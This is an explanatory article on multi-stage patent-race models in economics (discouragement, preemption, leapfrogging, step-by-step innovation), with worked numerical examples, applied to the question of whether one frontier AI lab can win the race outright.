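# Multi-Stage Race Models and Whether the Frontier AI Race Has a Single Winner

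## What a multi-stage race model is and what it can decide

A multi-stage race model is a mathematical description of a contest in which rivals pursue a valuable discovery through a series of intermediate breakthroughs. Economists built the first models in the 1980s to study patent races, in which the first firm to make an invention gains a legal monopoly over it and the other firms gain little or nothing. They have since used the same methods to study the companies that build advanced AI.

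A frontier lab is a company whose models are at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are frontier labs, and all five signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). China also has frontier labs.

Interest in multi-stage race models comes largely from the claim that whoever first reaches some level of AI will take everything. Anthropic made a version of this claim to investors in 2023, predicting in its pitch deck that the companies training the best AI models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to AIwire (2023), which took the passage from a TechCrunch report.

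### What "winner-take-all" can mean

The EA Forum entry *AI race* defines a technology race by its "winner-take-all" structure, in which the team that develops the technology first gets all or most of the benefits because feedback loops magnify early success. That definition covers at least three outcomes, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One is a lasting lead in capability, where a single lab keeps the best models whatever its rivals do, as the pitch deck predicted. Another is a market monopoly, where one lab gets nearly all the customers and profits. The last is power over everyone else. The EA Forum entry raises the possibility that the benefits of advanced AI are large enough to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that lets it impose its will on all rivals.

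A lab could have the best model without winning the market. In *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman compares the labs to companies building ever faster cars. Top speed matters to racing drivers, but most people are content with something much slower. Furman thinks the very best model does matter for cybersecurity and military espionage, where second best may fail altogether. He also observes that the labs' valuations and capital spending are what one would expect of firms in a "winner-take-most" business. He argues that Google's search engine and Facebook fitted that description because each user had a reason to be where the other users were. But a person using Claude loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT, and switching between them has so far been fairly easy.

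It is even harder to infer power from capability. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks which capabilities "leading in AI" refers to, how large the lead is, how long it lasts, and how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination. A race model can help answer the questions about size and duration. It contains no armies, factories or alliances, so a separate argument has to explain how a lead would become domination.

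Multi-stage race models can address three questions. The first is concentration, or whether the race ends with one lab, a few or many. The second is pace, or how hard the labs work and therefore how soon breakthroughs come. Pace matters for safety as well as profit, because a team can improve its chances by relaxing precautions. The third is persistence, or whether a lab that gets ahead stays ahead. Economists use the term "increasing dominance" when a lead tends to grow. Answering one question doesn't settle the others, since a market can have one leader at every moment but a different leader each year.

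### The parts of a race model

A stage is one step of the race, and a lab finishes it by achieving a breakthrough. Gan's model instead uses a continuous scale of capability, which runs from an AI that automates the engineering of machine-learning systems to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. These two milestones could serve as examples of breakthroughs. A staged model would place several steps between them and require each lab to complete the steps in order.

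Nobody knows in advance when a breakthrough will come, so the models treat its date as random. Each lab has a breakthrough rate, the chance per unit of time that it finishes its current stage. A lab with a rate of 0.5 a year waits two years on average and has a 39 percent chance of finishing within the first year. Economists usually call this the hazard rate. It is different from the "catastrophe hazard", which is the chance per unit of time that AI development causes a disaster that ends the race for everyone.

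A lab raises its breakthrough rate through effort, which stands for researchers, computing power and money. Each further increase in the rate is usually assumed to cost more than the last. In return, the lab gets a chance at the prize, which in a patent race is the stream of profits from the patent and in AI might be commercial leadership.

The state of the race is the number of stages each lab still has to finish. A lab that needs two more breakthroughs while its rival needs three has a lead of one stage. One can also measure the lead in time, as how long ago the leader had as many stages left as its rival has now. A one-stage lead may amount to a year when breakthroughs are rare, or a few weeks when they come quickly.

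The standard assumption is that the labs' choices of effort form a Markov perfect equilibrium. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) informally describes a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still affect payoffs. In a race, this means that a lab picks an effort level for each state and ignores how the race arrived there. The strategies form an equilibrium when each is the best reply to the others in every state, including states that the race may never reach. This last requirement excludes bluffs, such as a lab vowing to spend without limit to scare off a rival when it would do better to stop if the rival stayed in the race.

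For two labs the calculation fits on one line. Let v(m, n) be the value of the race to a lab that has m stages left while its rival has n. Let a be its own breakthrough rate, b the rival's, c(a) the cost of effort per unit of time and r the discount rate, the rate at which a delayed reward loses value. Then

r·v(m, n) = a·[v(m−1, n) − v(m, n)] + b·[v(m, n−1) − v(m, n)] − c(a),

where the lab chooses a to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The first term is the gain from finishing a stage, multiplied by the rate at which that happens. The second is the loss when the rival finishes one. At the end of the race v(0, n) equals the prize, and v(m, 0) equals whatever the loser gets. From there one can work backwards, state by state. In each state the lab raises its effort until the cost of a little more speed equals v(m−1, n) − v(m, n), the amount by which the next breakthrough would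 improve its position. Everything that a staged model predicts about effort comes from how that difference varies with the state.

### The race with one stage

The simplest case has a single breakthrough and two labs with constant success rates a and b. In any short interval, the labs' chances of success are in the ratio a to b, so the first lab wins with probability a/(a+b). The combined rate is a+b, so the expected time until one of them succeeds is 1/(a+b). With rates of 0.5 and 0.25 a year, the faster lab wins two-thirds of the time and the race lasts 16 months on average.

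Around 1980 economists used this model to ask how the number of competitors affects research. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure And Innovation*, each firm pays for its whole research programme at the start. Adding a rival lowers each firm's chance of winning the prize, so each firm buys less research. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption so that firms pay a running cost that stops as soon as anyone succeeds. In their version, adding a rival makes each firm work harder. A firm that wins gets the prize but gives up its place in the unfinished race. More rivals make that place worth less, so the firm gains more by winning.

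A small example shows the reversal. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a rate of x costs x²/2, and there is no discounting. A third competitor lowers each firm's rate from 0.50 to 0.47 under Loury's assumption that the cost is a lump sum, and raises it from 0.67 to 0.80 under Lee and Wilde's assumption that it is paid continuously until the race ends. The breakthrough comes sooner either way, because three firms together are faster than two. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, warns against treating the two results as flat contradictions, since one concerns a lump sum and the other a rate of spending. With running costs, each firm spends faster, but its expected total spending falls from 0.17 to 0.13 because the race ends earlier.

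Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond the point that is best for society. So the one-stage model can help explain the pace of innovation.

A model with a constant breakthrough rate cannot show whether a lead lasts, because past work doesn't affect a lab's chance of success. If one lab has worked for five years without success and another with the same rate opened this morning, each has an even chance of winning from here. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues conclude in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. Vickers agrees, arguing that past efforts matter in a race.

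### Adding stages

Dividing a race into stages lets past effort count toward winning. Doraszelski (2003) explains in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* that the usual staged model keeps the convenient assumption of a constant success rate within each stage but requires a firm to complete all the stages to win. Past work on an unfinished stage therefore doesn't make a firm more likely to finish it, but a firm that has completed more stages than its rivals is ahead.

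If two labs work at the same constant rate, each new breakthrough is equally likely to come from either. Suppose the leader needs one more breakthrough to win and the follower needs two. The follower wins only if it makes both of the next two breakthroughs, which has probability 1/4, so the leader wins with probability 3/4.

If both labs are one stage further from the end, the leader needs two breakthroughs and the follower needs three. If the leader makes the next one, it needs one more while the follower still needs three, and it wins with probability 7/8. If the follower makes it, the labs are level and the leader's chance is 1/2. The leader's overall chance is the average of the two, 11/16. With both labs another stage back, the same calculation gives 21/32.

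When the leader needs n breakthroughs and the follower needs n+1, one of them must win within the next 2n breakthroughs. If we count all 2n, including any that come after the win, the leader wins if it makes at least n of them. At equal speeds, each lab is equally likely to make more than half, so the lead changes the outcome only when the breakthroughs split evenly and the leader wins what would otherwise be a tie. An even split is less likely in a longer series, so a one-breakthrough lead matters less when more breakthroughs remain.

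| Breakthroughs the leader needs | Breakthroughs the follower needs | Leader's chance, equal speeds | Leader's chance, follower twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3/4 (75%) | 5/9 (56%) |
| 2 | 3 | 11/16 (69%) | 11/27 (41%) |
| 3 | 4 | 21/32 (66%) | 233/729 (32%) |
| 10 | 11 | 59% | 9% |

A lead of a given size therefore matters less when the finish is further away. In the last column, the follower's breakthrough rate is twice the leader's. Near the finish, the slower lab is still more likely to win because the follower has little time to catch up. With ten stages left, the lead makes little difference. Anyone who predicts that a lab will win because it leads now is therefore making an assumption about how many stages remain, which nobody knows for AI.

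These figures assume that each lab keeps the same speed whatever happens. But a lab that has fallen behind may cut its effort because its chance of winning the prize has dropped, which economists call the discouragement effect. A one-stage lead would then be worth more than the table shows.

### Where the models differ

Patent races have a finish line, a last stage after which the winner collects the prize and everyone stops. Furman sees no finish line in AI and expects the labs to race constantly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also models a race with no final prize. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Without a finish line, "the chance of winning" has no clear meaning, and the useful quantities are how long a lead lasts and how much it earns during that time.

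A lab can adjust its effort to the state of the race only if it can see its rivals' progress. Fudenberg and colleagues examined firms that learn of their rivals' research after a delay, which lets a follower catch up before the leader responds. Delay can also help a follower leapfrog the leader, overtaking in one move without first drawing level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the news that a rival has stopped arrives after a similar delay.

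A leader's advances may also reach its rivals through publication, staff moves, theft or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). These and other such routes are called diffusion. Furman assumes that the United States and China will copy from each other. In the fixed-speed example, a follower that obtains the leader's latest breakthrough without effort raises its chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately, so all labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead.

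Breakthroughs that speed up later ones have the opposite effect. In Gan's calibration, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, because AI models help do the research. Even if each finished stage only doubles a lab's rate, a leader with one stage left against a rival with two wins with probability 5/6 instead of 3/4.

Finally, the models divide the prize differently. Doraszelski lets the loser earn a smaller reward by imitating the winner's discovery. In Gan's model, each lab's chance of winning the commercial prize depends on when the labs arrive, and a parameter called contest sensitivity sets how strongly arriving earlier raises that chance. At the value Gan uses, a lab that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together. Gan chose that value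 to make the model's labs race at an assumed speed, so it isn't a measurement of the AI market. If the sensitivity were much higher, the first lab to arrive would be nearly certain to win the prize, even if it arrived only a week early.

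## A race with a finish line: why the laggard gives up

Economists built models of staged patent races in the 1980s partly to find out how far a lab that falls behind will cut its effort. In some of these models the laggard quits as soon as it falls behind at all, while in others it slows down somewhat and keeps a fair chance of winning. Which outcome occurs depends mainly on how much luck the race involves and how soon each side learns what the other has done.

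### Certain progress in full view

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, removed luck altogether. Two players take turns paying for progress toward a finish line, and the first to cross it wins a prize. Each payment buys a known distance, both players see every move, and neither can recover what they spend.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and moving d steps in one turn costs d². No player would dash more than 10 steps, because that would cost more than the prize. Lab A is 9 steps from the line, lab B is 11 steps away, and it is B's turn. Finishing at once would cost B 121. If B instead moved three steps closer for 9, A would dash to the line for 81 and keep a profit of 19, and B would have spent its 9 for nothing. B therefore does best to spend nothing, because A would pay 81 to win if B competed. With B out of the race, A can walk to the line in three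 moves of three steps, which cost only 27 in total.

The same reasoning extends backwards from the finish line. If both labs are within 10 steps of it, whichever moves first goes straight to the finish and wins. Further back, a lab may be able to jump to a position from which its rival cannot win, and the first to move does so. Everywhere else, either one lab proceeds as if it were alone or the prize is too far away for either to pursue. Rivalry therefore affects the first move at most. When the labs move more often, each move covers less ground and the region where moving first matters shrinks toward zero, so between two otherwise identical labs, the one ahead wins, however small its lead.

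In this model, a lab can deter a rival that is closer to the finish line if it values the prize more, discounts the future less or does research more efficiently. Vickers works out a case where the labs differ only in how much they value the prize, and progress rises with the square root of spending. By his formula, a lab that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can win from up to twice as far from the finish line.

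Harris and Vickers also looked at a player whose only aim is to stop its rival from winning, as an established monopolist might want to stop a newcomer. Such a player is even harder to beat because it doesn't have to finish the race. It only needs to be in a position where it could credibly block any advance by its rival. From many positions, neither side moves at all.

The obvious weakness is the certainty. Vickers himself calls it the least satisfactory aspect of these models.

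### Luck and late news

A laggard may give up even when discovery is random and it could still get lucky, as Fudenberg and colleagues showed in a 1983 paper. In their first example, a firm's breakthrough rate rises with the time it has spent on research, every active firm has the same running cost, and the prize is too small to support two research programmes from start to finish. The firm that started earlier is always more likely to make the next discovery. It is also the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against an active rival. After that it will never leave, so the other firm must. Both firms foresee this, so the later starter drops out immediately, even if it started only a day later and had almost as good a chance of winning. Fudenberg and colleagues call this "ε-preemption", after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small amount.

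They conclude that a follower needs some prospect of becoming the favourite, not just a chance of winning. Dividing the research into two stages can supply that prospect. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and a lab on the last stage pays 2 a year for a breakthrough rate of 1 a year. Without discounting, a lab alone on the last stage expects a profit of 8, while two labs there expect 4 each. On the first stage, a lab pays 3 a year for a rate of 0.5. While both labs are on that stage, a breakthrough is worth 8, so research brings in 4 a year on average and both continue. Once one lab gets through, a breakthrough is worth only 4 to the other, because it would have to share the last stage. Its research now brings in 2 a year on average and costs 3, so it quits. The laggard still gives up, but only after a breakthrough that either lab could have made first.

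Delayed information has a similar effect. In a third example, research involves no luck, but each firm learns of its rival's latest work one period late. In each period, a firm can stand still, walk (take one step) or run (take two), and running costs more than twice as much as walking. In this case the prize is 10, walking costs 0.5 and running costs 2, and the leader is one step from the end while the follower is two. If the leader always walked, the follower would run, tie and win half the time. If the leader always ran, the follower would quit, and the leader would waste money by running. Both firms therefore have to be unpredictable. The leader runs 60 percent of the time, while the follower runs 30 percent of the time and otherwise gives up. The follower wins 6 percent of races. Earlier in a race, a follower that draws level in this way can leapfrog the leader in the next period.

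A follower has little chance to catch up, since one that is two or more steps behind drops out at once. If competitors learn of each other's progress twice as fast, the largest gap a follower will try to close halves, and if they learn of it instantly, ε-preemption returns. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) allows for competitors whose progress is private and changes over time.

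A race can continue only because competitors don't know each other's progress. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) gives the first nuclear bomb as an example. Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations. The government went ahead, which the article attributes partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. The article also notes that a competitor who learns that it is far behind may give up. Frontier labs can test each other's released models but not the ones still in training, so they are more like competitors who learn of each other's progress after a delay than competitors who can always see it.

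### Two labs and two stages, solved

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) combines luck with freely chosen effort. In its model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) studies the same combination in a race with one intermediate step. The version in Vickers's thesis is simple enough to solve almost by hand.

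Two labs compete for a prize worth 1, and the first to complete two stages wins it. A lab chooses its breakthrough rate, which we can call its effort, and an effort of x costs x²/2 per unit of time. The loser gets nothing and there is no discounting. If a is a lab's own effort and b its rival's, a little more effort costs a, so the lab chooses a = v(m−1, n) − v(m, n). The value equation for staged races then reduces to

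a²/2 = b·[v(m, n) − v(m, n−1)].

The left side is the lab's expected gain from its own work after paying for it, and the right side is its expected loss from the rival's work. We can start at the finish and work backwards, a method game theorists call backward induction.

When the labs are level with one stage left, both choose the same effort a, and the loser's value is zero. So a = 1 − v and a²/2 = a·v, which give a = 2/3 and v = 1/3. Each lab wins half the time and spends 1/6 of the prize on average.

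**One lab ahead.** The leader needs one breakthrough and the follower two. Let x and y be their efforts and L and F the values of their positions. If the follower succeeds, the labs are level and each position is worth 1/3. The conditions are

x = 1 − L and x²/2 = y·(L − 1/3) for the leader,

y = 1/3 − F and y²/2 = x·F for the follower.

Eliminating L and F leaves two equations in the two efforts:

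x²/2 = y·(2/3 − x) and y²/2 = x·(1/3 − y).

The second gives y = √(x² + 2x/3) − x. Substituting this into the first and solving numerically gives x ≈ 0.379 and y ≈ 0.251. The leader's position is then worth about 0.621 and the follower's about 0.083. As a check, x²/2 and y·(2/3 − x) both equal about 0.072.

The leader makes the next breakthrough with probability 0.379/(0.379 + 0.251), or about 0.602. If the follower makes it, each lab then has an even chance of winning. The leader therefore wins with probability 0.602 + 0.398/2, or about 0.80.

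When the two rivals are level with two stages left, a breakthrough puts one in the lead and the other in second place. So a = L − v and a²/2 = a·(v − F). Solving these gives a = (2/3)·(L − F) ≈ 0.359, and each rival's position is worth about 0.262.

The follower works about a third less than the leader because its next breakthrough is worth less, which is called the discouragement effect. A breakthrough would win the leader the prize, but it would only bring the follower level, and the follower would then have to work hard for an even chance of winning.

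Most of the leader's advantage comes from needing fewer breakthroughs. If both sides worked at the same fixed speed, the leader would win 75 percent of the time, and the laggard's discouragement raises that to only 80 percent.

### When the labs work hardest

Vickers carried the calculation back to three stages. The table gives the efforts and the resulting odds.

| Leader needs | Follower needs | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Total effort | Leader's chance | Chance at fixed equal speeds |
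|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 80% | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 78% | 69% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 50% | 50% |

Total effort is greatest when the labs are level with one breakthrough to go. In a two-stage race that starts level, the first breakthrough lowers total effort by only 12 percent, from 0.72 to 0.63, because the leader speeds up slightly, which partly offsets the follower's slowdown. If the follower then catches up, total effort more than doubles and spending more than quadruples. The steepest drop, from 0.50 to 0.24, comes when the leader extends its lead to two stages with one left to complete, and the leader then slows down too.

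The race can be largely decided well before it ends. In the two-stage case, the first breakthrough moves the odds from even to four to one in the leader's favor and cuts the follower's expected profit by about two-thirds. But the follower still wins one race in five, so the result falls well short of ε-preemption.

Vickers also solved a tug-of-war, in which a lab wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. A lab that is one stage ahead makes the next breakthrough with probability 2/3, one that is two ahead with probability 4/5, and one that is three ahead with probability 8/9. When the follower is one stage behind, it works half as hard as it did when the labs were level, and when it is two behind, an eighth as hard. If winning takes a lead of three stages or more, a lab that is one stage ahead eventually wins about 80 percent of the time, and one that is two ahead about 96 percent. This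 is a strong form of increasing dominance, since each success makes the next one more likely. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, which replaces the separate stages with continuous progress and allows for unequal players, finds a similar discouragement effect.

Grossman and Shapiro allowed for discounting and for a fixed cost of staying active. They proved that the leader always outworks the follower and that both speed up if the follower draws level. The effect of a lab first pulling ahead is less clear. The leader has a reason to relax, because its rival is less of a threat, and a reason to hurry, because the prize is closer and delay costs more. A follower that stays in may even have to speed up in response to a faster leader. Grossman and Shapiro constructed an example of this, but found no such case in simulations over a wide range of costs, prizes and discount rates. More typically, the leader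 sped up and the follower slowed down.

A fixed cost can make a discouraged lab quit rather than slow down. Without one, the lab can always continue with a tiny, almost free programme. With one, it stays only if catching up is worth more than the lowest expected cost of a breakthrough. In the two-stage example, the follower leaves at a fixed cost of about 0.043 per unit of time, which is only about a fifth of what each lab spends when they are level near the end. A frontier lab can't stay in the race with a handful of researchers and a few chips, so a laggard may have to choose between a large programme and none.

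The example also suggests why a leader might refuse to sell its results. While one lab is ahead, the two positions are worth 0.70 in total. If the leader licensed its breakthrough and brought the follower level, the total would fall to 0.67 because the labs would waste more of the prize on competing with each other, so no licence fee could leave both better off. Grossman and Shapiro found that licensing becomes more attractive when the labs are impatient or when extra speed is very expensive, because having two labs work on the last stage is then more useful.

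### An objection from laggards that sped up

Doraszelski doubts that laggards usually get discouraged. He points out that when Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace. Celera, which had started as the underdog, still beat the project by completing a draft of the genome in 2000. Also in 2000, Intel responded to a rival's low-power chip by promising a version of its own processor that would match it and announcing technologies that would put Intel back in the lead. He also cites several empirical studies in which firms that were behind tried to catch up.

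He traces the problem to the assumption that past work on an unfinished stage does not improve a firm's chance of completing it. In his model, a firm's breakthrough rate depends on both its current effort and its accumulated knowledge. A firm with a large stock of knowledge may make the discovery even if it eases off, so it has less need to work hard. The follower has less knowledge to rely on and eventually works harder than the leader, though it may work less early on if knowledge brings increasing returns. Competition is not always fiercest when the firms are level.

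This objection is serious for AI, because research on an unfinished model usually leaves behind data, code and experience. The finding that the leader works harder therefore depends on how a modeller treats unfinished work. *Racing with uncertainty*, an experiment with the Harris–Vickers race, gives that finding only limited support.

### What could keep a laggard in the race

The two-stage example has two labs, one prize and no outside money. We can change these one at a time.

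Suppose each breakthrough also pays 0.25 to the lab that makes it, on top of the final prize of 1. A lab that falls behind at the first stage now cuts its effort by 9 percent instead of 30. Total effort hardly falls, and the leader's chance of winning drops from 80 to 77 percent. If each breakthrough pays only 0.05, the follower still cuts its effort by 24 percent. Intermediate prizes therefore do much to keep the follower working only if they are a sizeable fraction of the final prize, and even then they raise its chance of winning only slightly.

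Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, found a starker version of this in a race where whoever spends more on a stage is certain to win it. Without stage prizes, a lab that is one stage from defeat and needs two wins gives up completely against an equal rival. Winning the next stage would only bring it level, and the two sides would then spend as much between them as the final prize is worth. With a stage prize of 0.25, their formulas imply that the lab spends again and draws level 10 percent of the time, which gives it a 5 percent chance of the final prize. A lab that needs three wins instead of two has an even chance of winning the next stage. The leader could lose that stage and still be comfortably ahead, so both sides are fighting only over the 0.25. They also show that total spending in such a contest can exceed the value of the final prize, and by more when the contest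 can last for more stages.

Suppose the loser gets a second prize of 0.4 when the race ends, however far behind it is. Both labs are then competing for the 0.6 difference between winning and losing. Every effort in the table falls by 40 percent, but each lab's odds of winning don't change. The second prize slows the race without helping the laggard catch up, because the laggard gets it anyway. If the prize were larger for a loser that finished closer behind, it would reward each step of progress, as a stage prize does.

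**A third lab.** When one of three labs is a stage ahead and one breakthrough from the end, its effort is 0.47 and each follower's is 0.26. Each follower's effort is 31 percent lower than at the level start, so having a second follower doesn't prevent discouragement. Together, though, the followers work harder than the leader, and the leader's chance of winning is 73 percent, compared with 80 percent against a single follower. A lab that trails two leaders is much worse off, winning only 4 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent if all three worked at the same speed.

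**Outside investors.** Unconditional funding has no effect in the two-stage example, because a lab's effort depends on the gain from another breakthrough and the cost of achieving it. A grant can keep a lab from quitting if it covers a fixed cost on condition that the lab stays in the race. Otherwise, the investor has to pay for extra effort. If the investor covers half of the follower's costs until the labs are level, the follower is no longer discouraged and both labs choose an effort of exactly 4/9. The leader's chance of winning returns to 75 percent because the follower is still one breakthrough behind.

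Frontier labs meet all four conditions to some degree. They sell access to each model they release, and a lab without the best model can still find customers, as Furman's comparison with car buyers suggests. There are more than two labs. Some depend on outside investors, while Google and Meta can pay for research out of their advertising profits. A lab is therefore unlikely to give up completely after one setback while it still has money.

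The strength of the discouragement effect depends on two quantities that are hard to observe. The first is how much a laggard earns by reaching a stage months after its rival. In the calculation above, the laggard earns the full stage prize, but customers may pay much less for a model that only matches last year's best. The second is how much the labs and their investors expect to gain from the last stage. If they expect it to bring a decisive strategic advantage, this year's sales are small by comparison, and a lab that falls behind has nearly as much reason to slow down as it would with no sales.

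## A race with no finish line: catching up and overtaking

In a race with no finish line, a lab that falls behind hasn't lost a prize. It earns less than the leader until it catches up, and it can keep trying for as long as it can pay for research. The state of such a race is the gap between the labs, and profit flows at a rate that depends on the gap. For a lab that is g stages ahead (or behind, if g is negative), the value equation becomes

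r·v(g) = π(g) + a·[v(g+1) − v(g)] + b·[v(g−1) − v(g)] − c(a),

where π(g) is the lab's current profit and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. There is no last stage from which to work backwards, so economists have to solve for every gap at once. A breakthrough is worth the extra profit that it brings while the new gap lasts, and that depends on how fast the rival responds.

### Innovating to escape competition

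Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, used a race of this kind to study whether competition helps economic growth. In their model, each industry has two firms that compete on price, and each breakthrough cuts a firm's production costs by a fixed proportion. A laggard can draw level with one breakthrough, however far behind it is, but it needs another to take the lead. It may also draw level by imitation, which happens at a constant rate even if the laggard does no research.

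When two firms are level, they undercut each other and earn little. A firm that gets one step ahead can charge more than its costs without losing its customers. Fiercer competition reduces level firms' profits more than the leader's, so it increases the reward for getting ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the motive to escape competition.

A laggard has less to gain in the short term. If competition is fierce, it earns almost nothing now and would still earn almost nothing after catching up. It would profit only after a further breakthrough, which its rival might make first. A leader that is far ahead also has little reason to hurry, because it already earns nearly all the available profit.

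### How often the labs are level

The simplest version of the model limits the lead to one stage, so the leader stops doing research until its rival catches up. Aghion and colleagues use this version to approximate a race in which each breakthrough is so large that a second one would add almost nothing to the leader's profit.

Suppose a leader earns 0.8 a year, a laggard earns nothing and level labs earn 0.2 each. An effort of x again costs x²/2 a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Let x be the effort of each level lab, y the laggard's effort and h the imitation rate. The equilibrium conditions are

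x²/2 + (0.1 + h)·x = 0.6,

y²/2 + (0.1 + h + x)·y = 0.2 + x²/2.

The 0.6 is the annual profit a lab gains by moving from a tie into the lead, and the 0.2 is what a lab that is behind gains by catching up. Without imitation, the first equation gives x = 1 and the second gives y ≈ 0.516.

While the labs are level, either may break through, so the tie ends at a rate of 2x, or twice a year. While one leads, the laggard catches up at a rate of y + h, or 0.516 a year. In the long run, ties must end as often as they begin. If p is the share of time that the labs are level, then

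p·2x = (1 − p)·(y + h), so p = (y + h)/(2x + y + h).

Here p is 0.516/2.516, or about 20 percent. A tie lasts six months on average and a lead lasts almost two years.

One lab is therefore ahead 80 percent of the time, but it isn't always the same lab. Once the laggard catches up, each lab is equally likely to take the next lead. Five years from now, today's leader has a 44 percent chance of being ahead and today's laggard has a 36 percent chance. Knowing which lab leads today is therefore little help in predicting which will lead in five years.

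Imitation changes both the time spent level and the labs' efforts:

| Imitation rate per year | Effort of each level lab | Laggard's effort | Average length of a lead | Share of time level | Frontier breakthroughs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 23 months | 20% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 15 months | 38% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 10 months | 57% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 6 months | 80% | 0.43 |
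| 5 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 2 months | 96% | 0.22 |

The last column excludes breakthroughs that only let a lagging lab catch up. Imitation makes every lab work less, because a lead is worth less when it ends sooner. But it also brings the labs back to a tie more often, and when they are tied, both try to advance the frontier. This second effect is stronger at low rates of imitation, so progress speeds up, but the first is stronger at high rates.

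Tougher competition also has two effects: level labs try harder, but they are level less often. If level labs earned nothing, each would raise its effort from 1.00 to 1.17 to escape the tie. They would then be level only 16 percent of the time, and without imitation the frontier would advance slightly more slowly, at 0.38 breakthroughs a year. The laggard would still make an effort of 0.46 because drawing level, though it would bring no immediate profit, would give it a chance to take the lead.

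Aghion and colleagues also solved the model with no limit on the lead, using figures that roughly fit the postwar US economy. In this version, each breakthrough cut costs by about 12 percent. Firms level with their rivals still worked harder than leaders, and tougher competition raised growth in nearly every case. The exceptions occurred only when breakthroughs were assumed to be far too large to fit the data on growth and research spending.

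Assuming that one breakthrough closes any gap makes catching up too easy. Aghion and colleagues tried a variant in which catching up gets harder with distance. Leaders and level firms then did more research, since a larger lead was safer, while followers did less and ties became rarer. *Two Ways to the Top* lets the follower choose between a standard research method and a "crazy" one. A single success with either puts it ahead of the leader. The follower switches to the crazy method when the gap becomes large enough. Making that method cheaper encourages a distant follower, but a follower that is only slightly behind works less because falling further back would hurt it less. A lab far behind may therefore be more likely to gamble on an unusual approach than to quit.

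### What a leader has to lose

A leader that makes a breakthrough partly replaces its own existing profit, which economists call the replacement effect. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist that innovates gains only the difference between its new profit and its old one, while a newcomer has no old profit to lose.

In the one-stage race for a prize worth 1, two equal labs each choose an effort of 0.67. Suppose one of them also earns 0.2 a year from its existing model until somebody makes the breakthrough, which will make that model worthless. The incumbent's effort falls to 0.48. The challenger's falls only to 0.61, and it wins 56 percent of the time. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) also shows, in a more general model, that when success is uncertain, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the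 time.

She was replying to Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, who had argued in 1982 that monopolies tend to last. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year. If a rival patents a substitute, it will earn 4 and the monopolist's earnings will fall to 3. The rival would pay at most 4 a year for the patent, but the monopolist would pay up to 7 to keep the rival out. The monopolist might buy the patent even if it had no plans to use the invention. This efficiency effect arises because a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together.

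Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains when each argument applies. He and Newbery assumed that whoever spends the most is certain to get the patent. Reinganum treated success as uncertain and looked mainly at breakthroughs so large that the old product can no longer compete. A newcomer that wins with such a breakthrough earns as much as the monopolist would have, so the monopolist has no joint profit to protect. If the old product remains a close substitute, however, the efficiency effect can still apply even when research is uncertain. Gilbert says that, with plausible numbers, an incumbent can invest at more than twice the rate of a newcomer.

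The replacement effect also weakens when a rival is likely to succeed soon. The incumbent will then lose its old profit whatever it does, so it has little reason to delay. I therefore expect the effect to be weak for a frontier lab with several rivals close behind.

### Which way the gap moves

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) finds that the gap between two firms tends to move toward states where their combined payoff is larger, a principle that covers both arguments. When the gap widens slightly, the leader gains and the laggard loses, and each firm's effort depends on how much it stands to gain or lose. If the leader's gain exceeds the laggard's loss, the combined payoff rises with the gap and the leader works harder than the laggard.

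Suppose two labs at the same stage earn 4 each. If a one-stage gap changes their profits to 7 and 3, their combined profit rises from 8 to 10, which favors a wider gap. If the gap changes their profits to 6 and 1, their combined profit falls to 7, which favors a tie. A gap is more likely to raise combined profit when labs at the same stage sell nearly identical models and compete mainly on price, and more likely to lower it when their models suit different customers, so that both can earn well at the same time.

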